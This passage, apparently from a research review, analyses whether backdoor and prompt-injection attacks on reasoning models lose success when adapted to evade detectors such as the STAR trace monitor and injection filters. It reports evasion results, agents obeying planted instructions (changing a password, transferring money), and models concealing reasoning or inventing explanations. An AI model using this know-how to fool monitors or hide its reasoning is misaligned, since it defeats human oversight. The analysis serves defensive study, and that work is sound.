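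STAR measures how improbable a step would be without the prompt, not whether the step is malicious. If a user asks for every price in an invented currency, the conversion steps may score as high as an attack, although the model is doing what the user wants. If an attacker plants a mistake that the model often makes by itself, the step may score low because it is fairly probable even without the prompt.

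## What happened when attackers adapted to that detector?

Because STAR ignores the first 10 tokens of a trace, Park and colleagues tested an attack that moves the corruption to the start of the reasoning. In the original attack on the pencil sum, the model works out the right answer, 32, and then adds seven. In the adapted version, it starts from a wrong number and does the rest correctly. On questions with answers in words or letters, the model commits at the start to changing the answer and then reasons normally.

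The researchers adapted only one of their three attacks, the BadChain version that uses a string of characters as its trigger. They tried one adaptation for each type of question.

### The attack usually got weaker

The table below gives results for all 20 combinations of model and question set. Recall is measured at a 5% false positive rate. An asterisk marks a recall figure that is incompatible with the AUROC the paper reports for the same test.

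| Model | Questions | Success, original | Success, adapted | Recall, original | Recall, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | GSM8K | 69.6% | 49.6% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Llama3 8B | ASDiv | 70.2% | 66.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Llama3 8B | CSQA | 29.0% | 9.4% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Llama3 8B | StrategyQA | 86.0% | 84.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Llama3 8B | Letter | 41.8% | 8.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 54.8% | 3.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
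| Qwen3 8B | ASDiv | 59.8% | 2.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | CSQA | 95.2% | 8.0% | 100% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | StrategyQA | 92.8% | 77.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | Letter | 63.2% | 92.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | GSM8K | 68.0% | 17.4% | 100% | 51.5%* |
| Qwen3 32B | ASDiv | 92.4% | 36.6% | 97.8% | 51.5%* |
| Qwen3 32B | CSQA | 57.2% | 0.0% | 100% | – |
| Qwen3 32B | StrategyQA | 97.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 24.8% |
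| Qwen3 32B | Letter | 89.2% | 37.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
| Llama3.3 70B | GSM8K | 84.8% | 56.8% | 100% | 74.9% |
| Llama3.3 70B | ASDiv | 92.0% | 69.0% | 100% | 74.9% |
| Llama3.3 70B | CSQA | 72.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% | – |
| Llama3.3 70B | StrategyQA | 98.8% | 60.0% | 99.4%* | 0.3% |
| Llama3.3 70B | Letter | 99.8% | 27.8% | 40.7%* | 15.7% |

The success rate fell in 18 of the 20 combinations and rose in two, with an average fall of 35.3 percentage points. The largest drop was on CSQA with Qwen3 8B, from 95.2% to 8.0%. The CSQA attack stopped working altogether on both larger models. Llama3 8B had the smallest average fall (16 points) and Llama3.3 70B the largest (47 points).

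Park and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot have both high stealth and high success. They argue that distorting the start of the reasoning makes the rest less coherent, so the attack fails. They also report that STAR kept an AUROC above 0.99 and a recall above 90% on the major question sets. But only seven of the 18 combinations in which the adapted attack ever succeeded reach both figures, and all seven are on the 8B models. On the two larger models, recall never exceeded 85.2%.

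### Are the published figures consistent?

Calculating the undetected-success rate, *a*(1 − *r*), requires recall among successful attacks. Park and colleagues don't say they measured recall this way, but some of their figures imply it. All the success rates are multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 attempts. On GSM8K, the adapted attack on Qwen3 8B succeeded 16 times, and the reported recall of 0.9375 is exactly 15 out of 16. On CSQA, the attack on Llama3 8B succeeded 47 times, and the recall of 0.9149 is 43 out of 47. Neither recall matches a whole number of detected attacks out of 500.

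Nine other recall figures do not correspond to a whole number of detections among the successful attacks, so the researchers may have measured detection on a slightly different set of runs. For example, the adapted StrategyQA attack on Qwen3 32B succeeded 499 times, but the reported recall of 0.2475 fits 123 detections out of 497 and no whole number out of 499.

The AUROC, which is the detector's recall averaged over false positive rates from 0% to 100%, provides another check. Recall never falls as the false positive rate rises, so if it is *R* at 5% false positives, it is between 0 and *R* over the first 5% of the range and between *R* and 1 over the rest. The AUROC must therefore lie between 0.95*R* and 0.95 + 0.05*R*.

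Four of the recall and AUROC pairs that matter here fail this test. Two are for the adapted attack on Qwen3 32B, where a recall of 0.5146 allows an AUROC of at most 0.9757, but the paper reports 0.9797 on GSM8K and 0.9955 on ASDiv. The other two are for the original attack on Llama3.3 70B. On StrategyQA, as already mentioned, the AUROC is too low for the recall. On Letter, the recall allows an AUROC of at most 0.970, but the paper reports 0.9975. Swapping these two AUROCs makes both pairs possible, so the recall figures may be right. Three pairs for the BadChain attack with a phrase trigger, also on Llama3.3 70B, fail the test as well.

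The share of attempts that succeeded undetected depends on which figure in a pair is wrong. For Qwen3 32B on ASDiv, the share was at most 3.3% if the reported AUROC is right, because recall must then have been at least 91%, but it was 18% if the reported recall is right.

The paper also reports identical recall for GSM8K and ASDiv, both on Qwen3 32B (0.5146) and on Llama3.3 70B (0.7488). Two question sets with different numbers of successes would rarely have recall that matches to four decimal places, so at least one figure in each pair is probably a copying error. The calculation below leaves out the four figures that fail the AUROC test. It includes the Llama3.3 70B figures because they pass, but they are doubtful.

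### How many attacks succeeded undetected?

Each cell below gives the undetected-success rate for the original attack, followed by the rate for the adapted attack.

| Questions | Llama3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Llama3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → left out | 0% → 14.3% |
| ASDiv | 0.2% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.1% → left out | 0% → 17.3% |
| CSQA | 0% → 0.8% | 0% → 7.4% | 0% → 0% | 0.5% → 0% |
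| StrategyQA | 0.2% → 0% | 0.2% → 0% | 0% → 75.1% | left out → 59.8% |
| Letter | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 30.6% → 5.6% | left out → 23.4% |

Sixteen combinations have usable figures for both attacks. Adapting raised undetected success by more than one percentage point in four and lowered it by more than one point in one. In the other 11, it changed by at most one point, often because STAR still caught nearly everything.

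The result for Qwen3 32B on StrategyQA contradicts the claim that the trade-off is inevitable. The attack's success rate rose from 97.0% to 99.8% while the detector's recall fell from 100% to about 25%, so the share of attempts that succeeded undetected rose from zero to about 75%. That estimate holds whether recall covers all attempts or only successful ones, because nearly every attempt succeeded.

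Adapting the attack lowered its success rate for Llama3.3 70B from 98.8% to 60.0% on the same questions. But STAR caught only one of the 300 successes, so about 60% of all attempts succeeded undetected. Before the adaptation, that share was 0.6%, if the reported recall for the original attack is right.

With Qwen3 8B, adapting the attack on Letter raised its success rate from 63.2% to 92.8%, but STAR caught every success. On CSQA, the adapted attack on the same model was well hidden but succeeded in only 40 of 500 attempts. With Qwen3 32B, the adapted attack on Letter succeeded less often than the original, and STAR caught a larger share of the successes.

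Park and colleagues say that where detection got worse, the attack's success also tended to fall sharply. But across the 14 combinations with usable recall figures for both attacks, the correlation between the change in success and the change in recall is only about 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Without the CSQA result for Qwen3 8B, the correlation is −0.29, meaning that recall tended to fall more where success fell less. With so few points, neither value is strong evidence, but they don't support a dependable trade-off between evading detection and succeeding. Adapting the attack commonly made it less successful, but on StrategyQA with the larger models, most attempts still succeeded undetected.

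### What counted as a success?

Park and colleagues do not define success. The definition matters for StrategyQA because reversing an answer makes it wrong only if the model would otherwise have been right. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues reported two rates for BadChain. One is roughly how often the model follows the planted step, and the other is how often it reaches the attacker's exact answer. For GPT-4 on StrategyQA, the two rates were 99.1% and 80.4%. For Llama2 on competition maths, they were 82.4% and 5.0%, because the model usually got the problem wrong anyway.

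The gap can be smaller on newer models. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) used a BadChain attack on Qwen3-14B, whose size is between those of the two Qwen3 models in the STAR tests. With no defence, the model wrote the planted step in 86.7% of cases and reached the target answer in 83.3%. They tested maths and multiple-choice questions, but not StrategyQA.

The 99.8% success rate on StrategyQA is therefore probably the share of attempts in which Qwen3 32B followed the planted step. It could be the share of wrong answers only if the model would otherwise have answered almost every question correctly. If the ratio between the two rates was the same as for GPT-4, and STAR was equally likely to catch an attempt whether or not it produced a wrong answer, then about 61% of attempts, rather than 75%, would still have produced a wrong answer undetected.

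If success instead means that the model gives the attacker's answer, some successes are ordinary mistakes. Xiang and colleagues also tried two weaker attacks that changed the answers in the worked examples without planting a reasoning step. With these attacks, models gave the attacker's answer on CSQA only 3.1% to 6.6% of the time, and many of those answers may have been ordinary mistakes.

The 8.0% success rate for Qwen3 8B on CSQA is not much higher. STAR's AUROC there was 0.46, which means it tended to rate successful attacks as slightly less suspicious than harmless traces. Ordinary model errors would produce a similar result, so the 7.4% undetected-success rate may include few real attacks.

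The 60% for Llama3.3 70B on StrategyQA may need a similar correction. In the BadChain experiments, four models got between 17% and 27% of these questions wrong with no attack. Subtracting 27 points would leave about a third of all attempts as undetected wrong answers caused by the attack. Guessing would also get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so the attack may have disrupted the model's reasoning more than it steered the model to a particular answer.

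The scoring may also exaggerate how much the attack's success fell on maths problems. The original attack multiplied the right answer by a fixed number. The adapted attack corrupts a number near the start, which usually leads to a different wrong answer. If the researchers counted only the original attack's target answer as a success for both attacks, they missed cases in which the adapted attack worked.

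### How hard did the attacker try?

The attacker in this test knew about the burn-in period and made one change in response. Park and colleagues did not search for better wording, vary how much the attack favoured stealth over success, or let the attacker learn from the detector's scores. A more determined attacker might therefore do better in any of the combinations.

The test also lacked a control for changing the attack without trying to hide it. Xiang and colleagues found that a small change can weaken BadChain even when there is no detector to evade. In one experiment with GPT-4, they moved the trigger to a different place in the question but left the worked examples unchanged. The success rate fell from 97% to 10% on GSM8K but stayed at about 100% on StrategyQA. The mismatch between the examples and the question may explain the fall on GSM8K, and the STAR test changed the examples too,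 so the two experiments aren't equivalent. Still, some of the losses that Park and colleagues attribute to evasion could come from changing an attack that is easily disrupted on maths questions.

How an attacker adapts can make a large difference to detection. Zhang and colleagues built a detector for backdoored models that reason about images, and tested it against five adapted attacks aimed at different parts of the detector. All five attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time, but the detector's recall ranged from 78% to 97%. Testing only one attack could easily have missed the most evasive. The attacker in that study also controlled the model's training, and so had far more freedom than one who can only edit a prompt.

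The only harm in the STAR test is a wrong answer to a short question. Some real attacks have a similar aim, such as making a model give a particular wrong total for an invoice or simply say yes to a loan.

The defender could also adapt, by removing the burn-in period. Doing so ruined detection on the letter puzzle and cut recall for Llama3 8B on CSQA from 100% to 23%. But on StrategyQA, recall against the original attack stayed above 99% on both 8B models, so an operator whose system only answers yes-or-no questions might not need the burn-in period. Park and colleagues did not test whether the detector would then catch the adapted attack, or whether removing the burn-in period would work on the larger models.

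### Why might a yes-or-no attack survive?

On average, the attack's success rate fell by 13 points on StrategyQA and 36 points on the two sets of maths questions. The following explanation is conjecture. In a maths problem, the model has to carry an early wrong number through every later step, and it can return to the right number at any point because the question still contains it. On a yes-or-no question, the model can reason normally and reverse its answer at the end. There is also only one wrong answer, so any wrong answer is the one the attacker wants.

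Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, provide some support for the part about maths. They took correct traces, altered one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B-IT usually ignored the altered step and carried on with the right calculation, reaching a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it reached a wrong answer in 40.9% of cases.

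Jia and Mu attribute the difference mainly to how hard the task is for the model, not to whether it involves numbers. When they altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, the error carried through in 64.5% of cases. A maths attack that starts early might therefore survive on problems that are hard for the model. Their experiment also had no malicious prompt, whereas the doctored examples in BadChain keep steering the model to follow the corrupted step.

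The evidence is mixed on whether early errors do less damage than late ones. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) inserted errors at different points in correct solutions to maths problems. Late errors were more likely to make the final answer wrong, while models often recovered from early ones. If that also holds under attack, moving the corruption to the start gives the model more chances to correct it. But *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a small error in the first step substantially lowers a reasoning model's final accuracy.

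The STAR results don't fully fit the conjecture either. An attack on CSQA also only needs to change the final answer, yet its success fell by 59 points on average, more than on any other question set. CSQA has five options, so the model must pick a particular wrong one, which may explain part of the difference. On Llama3 8B, the adapted attack on ASDiv lost only 3.4 points even though it had to corrupt a calculation.

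The conjecture also concerns why the attack still worked on StrategyQA, not why it escaped detection. On both 8B models, the adapted attack usually succeeded, and STAR caught every success. The larger models may have reversed their answers without writing much about the reversal after the first 10 tokens, but Park and colleagues do not show the traces needed to check this.

A more direct test would give a model each problem in both forms, such as "How many pencils does the class have left?" and "Does the class have more than 35 pencils left?", with the same corruption at the start of the reasoning. If the attack survived much more often on the yes-or-no questions, the form of the answer would be the likely reason, because the calculation would be identical.

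## Why would hiding the reasoning weaken the attack?

Changing an attack to escape STAR usually made it less successful, and there are at least three possible reasons. In the pencil sum, the added seven may be what produces the wrong answer, so that no line the detector accepts would lead to 39. The attacker may also have to word the planted instruction more gently to get a less conspicuous line, and the model may then ignore the instruction. Or the model may have to both add the seven and keep the trace looking normal, and do one of these badly.

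If the wording of the attack is the problem, an attacker can get round it by trying other wordings. If the model struggles to do two tasks at once, a more capable model may manage both. Neither change helps if the model needs the written steps to reach the wrong answer.

### The written steps do the work

Hiding the reasoning has to weaken the attack if the model cannot reach the attacker's result without writing certain steps, the detector flags those steps, and any version of them that the detector doesn't flag no longer leads to the result. The last condition is the least certain, because a model can often write the same step in several ways. An attack would refute this argument if it still worked after someone deleted the steps from the trace or replaced them with harmless-looking ones.

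Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether the text of a trace affects the answer. They asked three reasoning models 50 questions that each called for a list of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose questions for which one item (here Albert Einstein) almost always appears. They then inserted a line into the trace that gave a reason for leaving that item out, and let the model continue. Some reasons were outrageous, such as hatred of humans, while others were plausible, such as pseudoscientists' misuse of Einstein's name. The table gives the share of answers that included the expected item, from 15,000 answers without an inserted line and 30,000 with one.

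| Model | No inserted line | Outrageous reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The contents of the trace can clearly change the answer. The experiment doesn't show that the trace is necessary for the answer, since a model could leave Einstein out without writing anything about it in the trace. Hao and colleagues also had direct access to the traces, which an outsider wouldn't have.

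The last two columns are relevant to the shaky premise. Replacing an outrageous reason with a plausible one made no real difference on Qwen3-235B, but weakened the effect by 6 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 17 on DeepSeek-R1. A less alarming line can therefore preserve most of the effect. But both versions still included the decision to omit the item, so a detector that compares the trace with the user's request might catch either.

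Hao and colleagues also asked the models afterwards why they had left the item out. When the reason was outrageous, the models' answers disclosed its influence in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases and otherwise gave a made-up explanation. A defender therefore can't rely on questioning the model later instead of reading its trace.

How much the answer depends on the reasoning steps varies with the difficulty of the task. In Jia and Mu's altered-step experiment, the error reached Gemma-2-9B-IT's answer on 22.3% of exam questions from many subjects, which falls between the rates for easy maths (3.9%) and hard reasoning tasks (40.9%). The rates for exam subjects ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for general facts about the world. The 40.9% figure is probably too high. Two people who checked a random sample by hand put the rates at 0% for easy maths, 15% for exam questions and 24%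 for hard tasks, which is the same order with a smaller gap between easy and hard tasks.

How often the error reaches the answer also depends on the model. On the same hard tasks, it did so in 65.5% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B but 16.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to reason, which more often ignored or corrected the altered step. Such a model should be harder to mislead with a single false step, whether or not the attacker is trying to hide it.

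Jia and Mu found that early alterations affected the answer more often than late ones (33.5% against 22.5%). If that also holds under attack, moving a false step to the start of the trace shouldn't by itself weaken the attack.

### When does an agent decide to obey?

An agent may not need to calculate anything to follow a planted instruction. If its behaviour is already decided when it reads the instruction, changing the reasoning that follows may not weaken the attack.

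Jia and colleagues measured when the outcome is settled. They used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, messaging, office and travel tasks with planted instructions. They replayed recorded episodes up to the moment at which the agent first read the planted text, then ran the rest of each episode four or eight times. Let *p*(*s*) be the share of reruns from starting point *s* in which the agent obeys, and let *m* be the share over all starting points. The part of the variation in outcomes that was settled at reading time is

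*V* = variance of *p*(*s*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)].

*V* is 1 if the starting point fully determines whether the agent obeys, and 0 if the agent is equally likely to obey from every starting point. If the agent obeys 90% of the time from one starting point and 10% of the time from another, *m* is 0.5, the variance is 0.16 and *V* is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64.

For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 when the model acted without written reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. To see when the rest of the variation was settled, the researchers cut the reasoning off at several points and let the model continue four times from each cut. In the banking tasks, the settled share of the variation rose from 66% at reading time to 78% after three tenths of the reasoning, 84% after half and 87% after seven tenths. The reasoning therefore plays a part in the decision, because all reruns of an episode start from the same text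 and only what the model generates afterwards can make their outcomes differ.

Reasoning can be necessary to an attack even when *V* is high. A model that always wrote out the same necessary calculation, for example, would have a *V* of 1. Comparing success rates with and without written reasoning is a better way to tell whether attacks need it. Qwen3-8B obeyed in 42% of runs without written reasoning and 32% with it, so most of these attacks evidently didn't need any. With written reasoning, the rate for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B rose from 6% to 51% on the banking tasks, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 62% to 80% on banking and messaging. Hiding the reasoning might therefore weaken attacks much more on Nemotron than on Qwen3-8B, although nobody in this experiment tried to hide anything.

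The reasoning can also determine the outcome without revealing it. In one banking run, the planted text asked the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had not mentioned a password or the planted text, and had concluded that the user's message was unclear. The agent then changed the password, and it did the same in all four continuations from that point. Six language models that read the partial trace all rated the risk close to zero.

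In another run, the agent wrote that the planted request was unrelated to its task, then transferred money to the attacker's account with its next call. A detector that relied on the agent's statement would have let the transfer through. The agent was SmolLM3-3B, a small model that obeyed only about one time in eight and behaved erratically with or without written reasoning. Jia and colleagues treat it as a boundary case. The run shows that a trace can contradict the action that follows, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens in stronger agents.

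### A gentler instruction may be a weaker one

Another argument is that the attacker has to tone down the planted instruction to make the trace look more innocent. On this account, the attack weakens because models follow toned-down instructions less often.

Comparing the two rates reported for BadChain, how often the model follows the planted step and how often it reaches the attacker's answer, could show whether rewording made the instruction too weak. If it did, both rates should fall together. If the model still follows the reworded instruction as often as before but the attack fails, a weak instruction can't be the reason.

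Wording affects whether an agent obeys an instruction, even when nothing is hidden. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one harmless rule to the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a job. The rule required a certain comment under every function the agent added or changed. Each agent attempted 86 programming tasks three times with each of four wordings of the rule. The table gives the share of sessions in which the agent fully complied.

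| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional ("if you ...") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("never ...") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

The conditional wording did worse than both direct ones on all three models. Wording matters a great deal, but force alone doesn't explain the differences, because a prohibition is forceful and Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b obeyed it less than any other wording. Tsuchida and colleagues used only one sentence for each wording, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentence.

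The evidence from planted instructions is also mixed. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of instructions planted in an agent's stored memory, explicit requests worked far more often than indirect ones on two of the three models. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that a neutrally worded instruction succeeded 25% of the time and an authoritative one 60%, but each was tried only 20 times, so the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.054). Friendly wording did about as well as authoritative wording, which again suggests that an instruction doesn't need forceful wording to succeed.

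Some models are less likely to follow an instruction when it is openly hostile. In *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in invisible characters, openly adversarial framing lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% on Claude Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% on GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% on Claude Sonnet. In Jia and colleagues' banking tasks, Qwen3-8B without written reasoning followed 60% of planted messages written as if they came from the user and 36% of those openly presented as an override. A less blatant instruction can therefore be both harder to notice and more effective.

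An attacker who can test wordings on the target model would probably avoid much of this weakening, but one with only one attempt or no access to the model might not. The argument also doesn't fit the STAR experiment well, because Park and colleagues changed where the false step came in the reasoning and didn't set out to soften the instruction.

### Hiding is a second task

A model under attack may already have to do both the user's task and the attacker's. Keeping its reasoning looking normal adds another demand. The argument that this weakens the attack assumes that extra demands lower performance and that the attacker's task is the one that suffers. The second assumption isn't obvious, since the model could equally well stop hiding its reasoning or do the user's task badly.

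This argument would be weaker if evidence showed that models can meet a comparable harmless demand without performing worse, or that an attack regains its success rate once someone else does the disguising.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how an ordinary formatting rule affects accuracy on three kinds of question. Each cell gives accuracy without a rule, then with one.

| Questions | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
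|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 88.8% → 88.9% | 92.2% → 91.5% | 91.1% → 90.7% |
| Multiple-choice exams | 82.2% → 76.5% | 77.8% → 68.4% | 81.1% → 71.3% |
| Maths word problems | 93.3% → 85.9% | 87.8% → 84.4% | 94.4% → 83.3% |

The formatting rule barely lowered scores on questions that need only recall, but lowered them by 3 to 11 points on the others. If disguising the reasoning has a similar effect, it should barely weaken an attack that needs little reasoning.

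The kind of rule matters as well. Mittal found that models kept rules about avoiding a word or a punctuation mark almost as reliably when they also had a maths problem to solve. Compliance with rules about how to end or format the answer fell much more, by up to 50 points, though each of these figures rests on only six prompts. Hiding may therefore be easy when the model only has to leave something out. These figures don't measure how keeping the rules affected the models' maths.

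A replication from August 2025 tested disguised reasoning on 152 science questions, chosen because Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than 50% better on them when it reasoned in writing than when it answered immediately. The replicators told three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o) to solve the questions while disguising which science they were reasoning about. Other models then read the reasoning and rated how likely it was to involve the disguised subject.

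The models lost much of their accuracy when told to disguise their reasoning, and the monitors often caught them anyway. The weakest monitor, GPT-4o-mini, had an average AUROC of 0.822, and o3 had 0.943. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.822 could still miss many cases at a strict threshold. The disguise instructions came from tests on a different model, so better-fitted ones might have reduced accuracy less. The replicators established that the reasoning was necessary for only one of the three models.

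Those results come from reasoning that the models wrote as part of their answers. When the replicators turned on the Claude models' separate reasoning mode, the monitors caught nearly every attempt, because the models began their traces by stating their plan to disguise the subject. Trying to hide the reasoning can therefore leave evidence, as well as make the main task harder.

An October 2025 stress test likewise found that concealment almost always made models less successful at a hidden task, though the monitors' detection rate fell sharply for some models.

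None of this shows whether disguised reasoning might lead to wrong answers because disguising is a second task that distracts the model or because the altered steps no longer solve the problem. An experimenter could test this by disguising finished steps, putting them back into the trace and letting the model continue. The model would then have no disguising to do, so any remaining loss of accuracy would come from the altered steps. If accuracy recovered, the original loss came from the extra work of disguising them.

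The size of any loss may also depend on the model's capability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that jailbreaks damaged performance less in more capable models, although some loss tended to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

### Necessary reasoning can still leave things out

The argument that hiding the reasoning must weaken the attack depends on necessary reasoning, which is reasoning the model has to write out to produce its answer or action. But even necessary reasoning may not reveal what the defender wants to know.

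*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) separates four levels of necessity, each of which includes the requirements of the one before. The factor is whatever the monitor looks for, such as the influence of a planted instruction. A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one token. The attack examples are invented.

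| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | An agent forwards an email, which it could do without reasoning |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | A model has to add up a long invoice but can inflate the total in one go at the end |
| 2 | Processing the factor, perhaps as a slight bias spread over the reasoning | A planted comment tilts many small judgements about a job applicant |
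| 3.*m* | At least *m* forward passes in a row devoted mainly to the factor | A model works out a particular false total over several lines |

At Level 1, the trace can contain pages of necessary arithmetic without mentioning the attack. At Level 2, the attack depends on the reasoning, but the trace may never include a sentence specifically about the attack. Even at Level 3.*m*, the trace is not guaranteed to reveal the attack, because the model could in principle write unrelated words while reasoning internally.

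### How often does the trace mention what mattered?

To measure such omissions, Bürger and colleagues compare how often a factor must have influenced the answer with how often the trace shows it doing so. Let *p*₁₁ be the probability that a reasoning model gives a certain answer when the factor is in the prompt, and *p*₀₁ the probability when it is not. Then

*R* = (*p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁)/*p*₁₁

is the smallest share of those answers that the factor can have influenced. (If the difference is negative, *R* is zero.) The articulation rate is the share of traces leading to the answer in which the model visibly uses the factor in its reasoning. The monitorability score is

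*M* = min(1, articulation rate/*R*).

Suppose a model always reaches the right diagnosis when it sees a certain laboratory value, and reaches it half the time when it doesn't. Then *R* is (1 − 0.5)/1, or 0.5. If only 20% of the traces with the right diagnosis mention using the value, *M* is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so at least three fifths of the influence goes unmentioned. If 60% mention it, *M* is 1. The traces could still be incomplete, because *R* is only a minimum and the model may have relied on the value every time. A model whose traces listed every fact in the prompt as used would also score 1.

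In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B used 22 facts from each thyroid patient's record to choose among ten diagnoses. The researchers removed one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 traces for each version of a record. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they calculated a separate score from cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning.

In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average. Whether the record mentioned a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either fact openly, so *M* was close to zero for both. Another language model labelled which facts each trace had used, matching hand-made labels about 95% of the time on these records. Traces from a separate set of simulated diagnoses also mostly left out sex and age.

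These omissions could still have been harmless for monitoring if the model had applied the fact in a single step at the end, as at Level 1. To check, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the fact and found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. They then put the fact into the prompt, kept the trace and the model's internal record of it fixed, and asked for the answer. The answer moved by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. When they fixed only the words of the trace, it moved by 8% and 22%.

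Most of the influence therefore passed through the reasoning, which puts these cases at Level 2 or above. But the evidence is narrow, because this check covered one diagnosis and 13 or 14 patients for each fact. Bürger and colleagues don't know how the influence works. The fact might slightly bias many reasoning steps, or the model might apply different normal ranges to men and women without stating this in its reasoning.

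### How far does the objection reach?

All these tasks were benign, nobody attacked the models or asked them to conceal anything, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. But if a trace omits a factor without any effort to hide it, an attacker who can attack through that factor has nothing to disguise and doesn't have to weaken the attack to evade detection.

The unmentioned influences were also fairly weak. Suppose an attacker wants a wrong answer 90% of the time and the model would otherwise give that answer 2% of the time. Then *R* is (0.9 − 0.02)/0.9, or about 0.98, compared with 0.19 and 0.24 in the thyroid cases. It remains unclear whether an influence that strong could pass through necessary reasoning and still go unmentioned. Some attackers would settle for a weaker influence, such as one that shifts a fifth of a lender's decisions.

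A slight bias might also escape a statistical detector. If it made many tokens 1.5 times as probable, STAR's running sum would stay at zero however many there were, because a token must become 7.4 times as probable to raise the sum.

### Which attacks should pay?

The evidence suggests that hiding the reasoning should weaken the attack most when the attacker's result needs several written steps beyond those that serve only the user's task. The model may need to work toward the attacker's goal for many tokens in a row to reach a particular false total in a long calculation, or to plan an unfamiliar series of actions as an agent. A detector could find those steps, and an attacker who changes them to hide the attack risks losing the result.

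Forwarding an email or approving a job application usually needs no such steps. The model may reason at length about the user's request and still do what the attacker wants while barely mentioning it. The adapted STAR attack on multiple-choice questions doesn't fit this explanation well, because it seems to need just as little reasoning but mostly failed.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable at Level 3.*m* when *m* is large enough, but they didn't test that level. How large *m* has to be will vary between models, since one model may do in a single pass what another has to write out. Even at that level, hiding the reasoning might not weaken the attack. The models in the list experiment followed a plausible reason nearly as often as an outrageous one, and an attacker who finds an innocent-looking version of every necessary step could avoid suspicion without dropping any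 of them.

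## Do other detectors impose the same cost?

Adapting an attack to evade STAR usually made it less successful, although many adapted attacks on yes-or-no questions still worked undetected. Researchers have tested other detectors against attackers who tried to evade them, and several report that few attacks got through. Those results alone don't show that hiding weakened the attacks, because the ones that failed may have stopped working or may have worked as well as before but still been detected.

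To tell these cases apart, you need to know what the detector reads, what the attacker knew and wanted, and whether anyone checked that the disguised attack still worked. The clearest measurement of how hiding weakens an attack comes from detectors that don't read reasoning.

### A cost with no reasoning involved

Biswas tested two filters, Prompt-Guard-2 and ProtectAI-v2, which score incoming text before a model acts on it. The test used 91 prompt injections, 13 from each of seven categories. An automatic rewriter produced four versions of each injection, phrased as ordinary document text, and the attacker kept the one the filter scored as least suspicious. The attacker could see the filter's scores but not its internals. Biswas then ran the chosen versions on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to see whether the model still followed them.

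| | Prompt-Guard-2 | ProtectAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacks that the filter missed | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Rewritten attacks that the filter missed | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Success rate, original | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Success rate, rewritten | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Undetected-success rate, rewritten | 15.4% | 16.5% |

The evasion cost was 23 percentage points for one filter and 19 for the other. Rewriting probably left the attacker worse off overall. Biswas doesn't report how many of the 91 original injections worked undetected. If the filters missed working and failing attacks equally often, the share would be about 23% for Prompt-Guard-2 and 25% for ProtectAI-v2. A larger sample of 210 injections on the same model gave similar rates, 23% and 29%. The rate probably fell after rewriting, but this isn't certain because the 95% intervals for the rewritten attacks extend up to 23% and 24%.

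Hiding from these filters didn't help the attacker because the filters were already weak. Prompt-Guard-2 missed 59% of the original attacks, so by the break-even formula the rewritten ones had to keep about 59% of the original success rate, but they kept 40%. For ProtectAI-v2, they had to keep about 78% and kept 51%.

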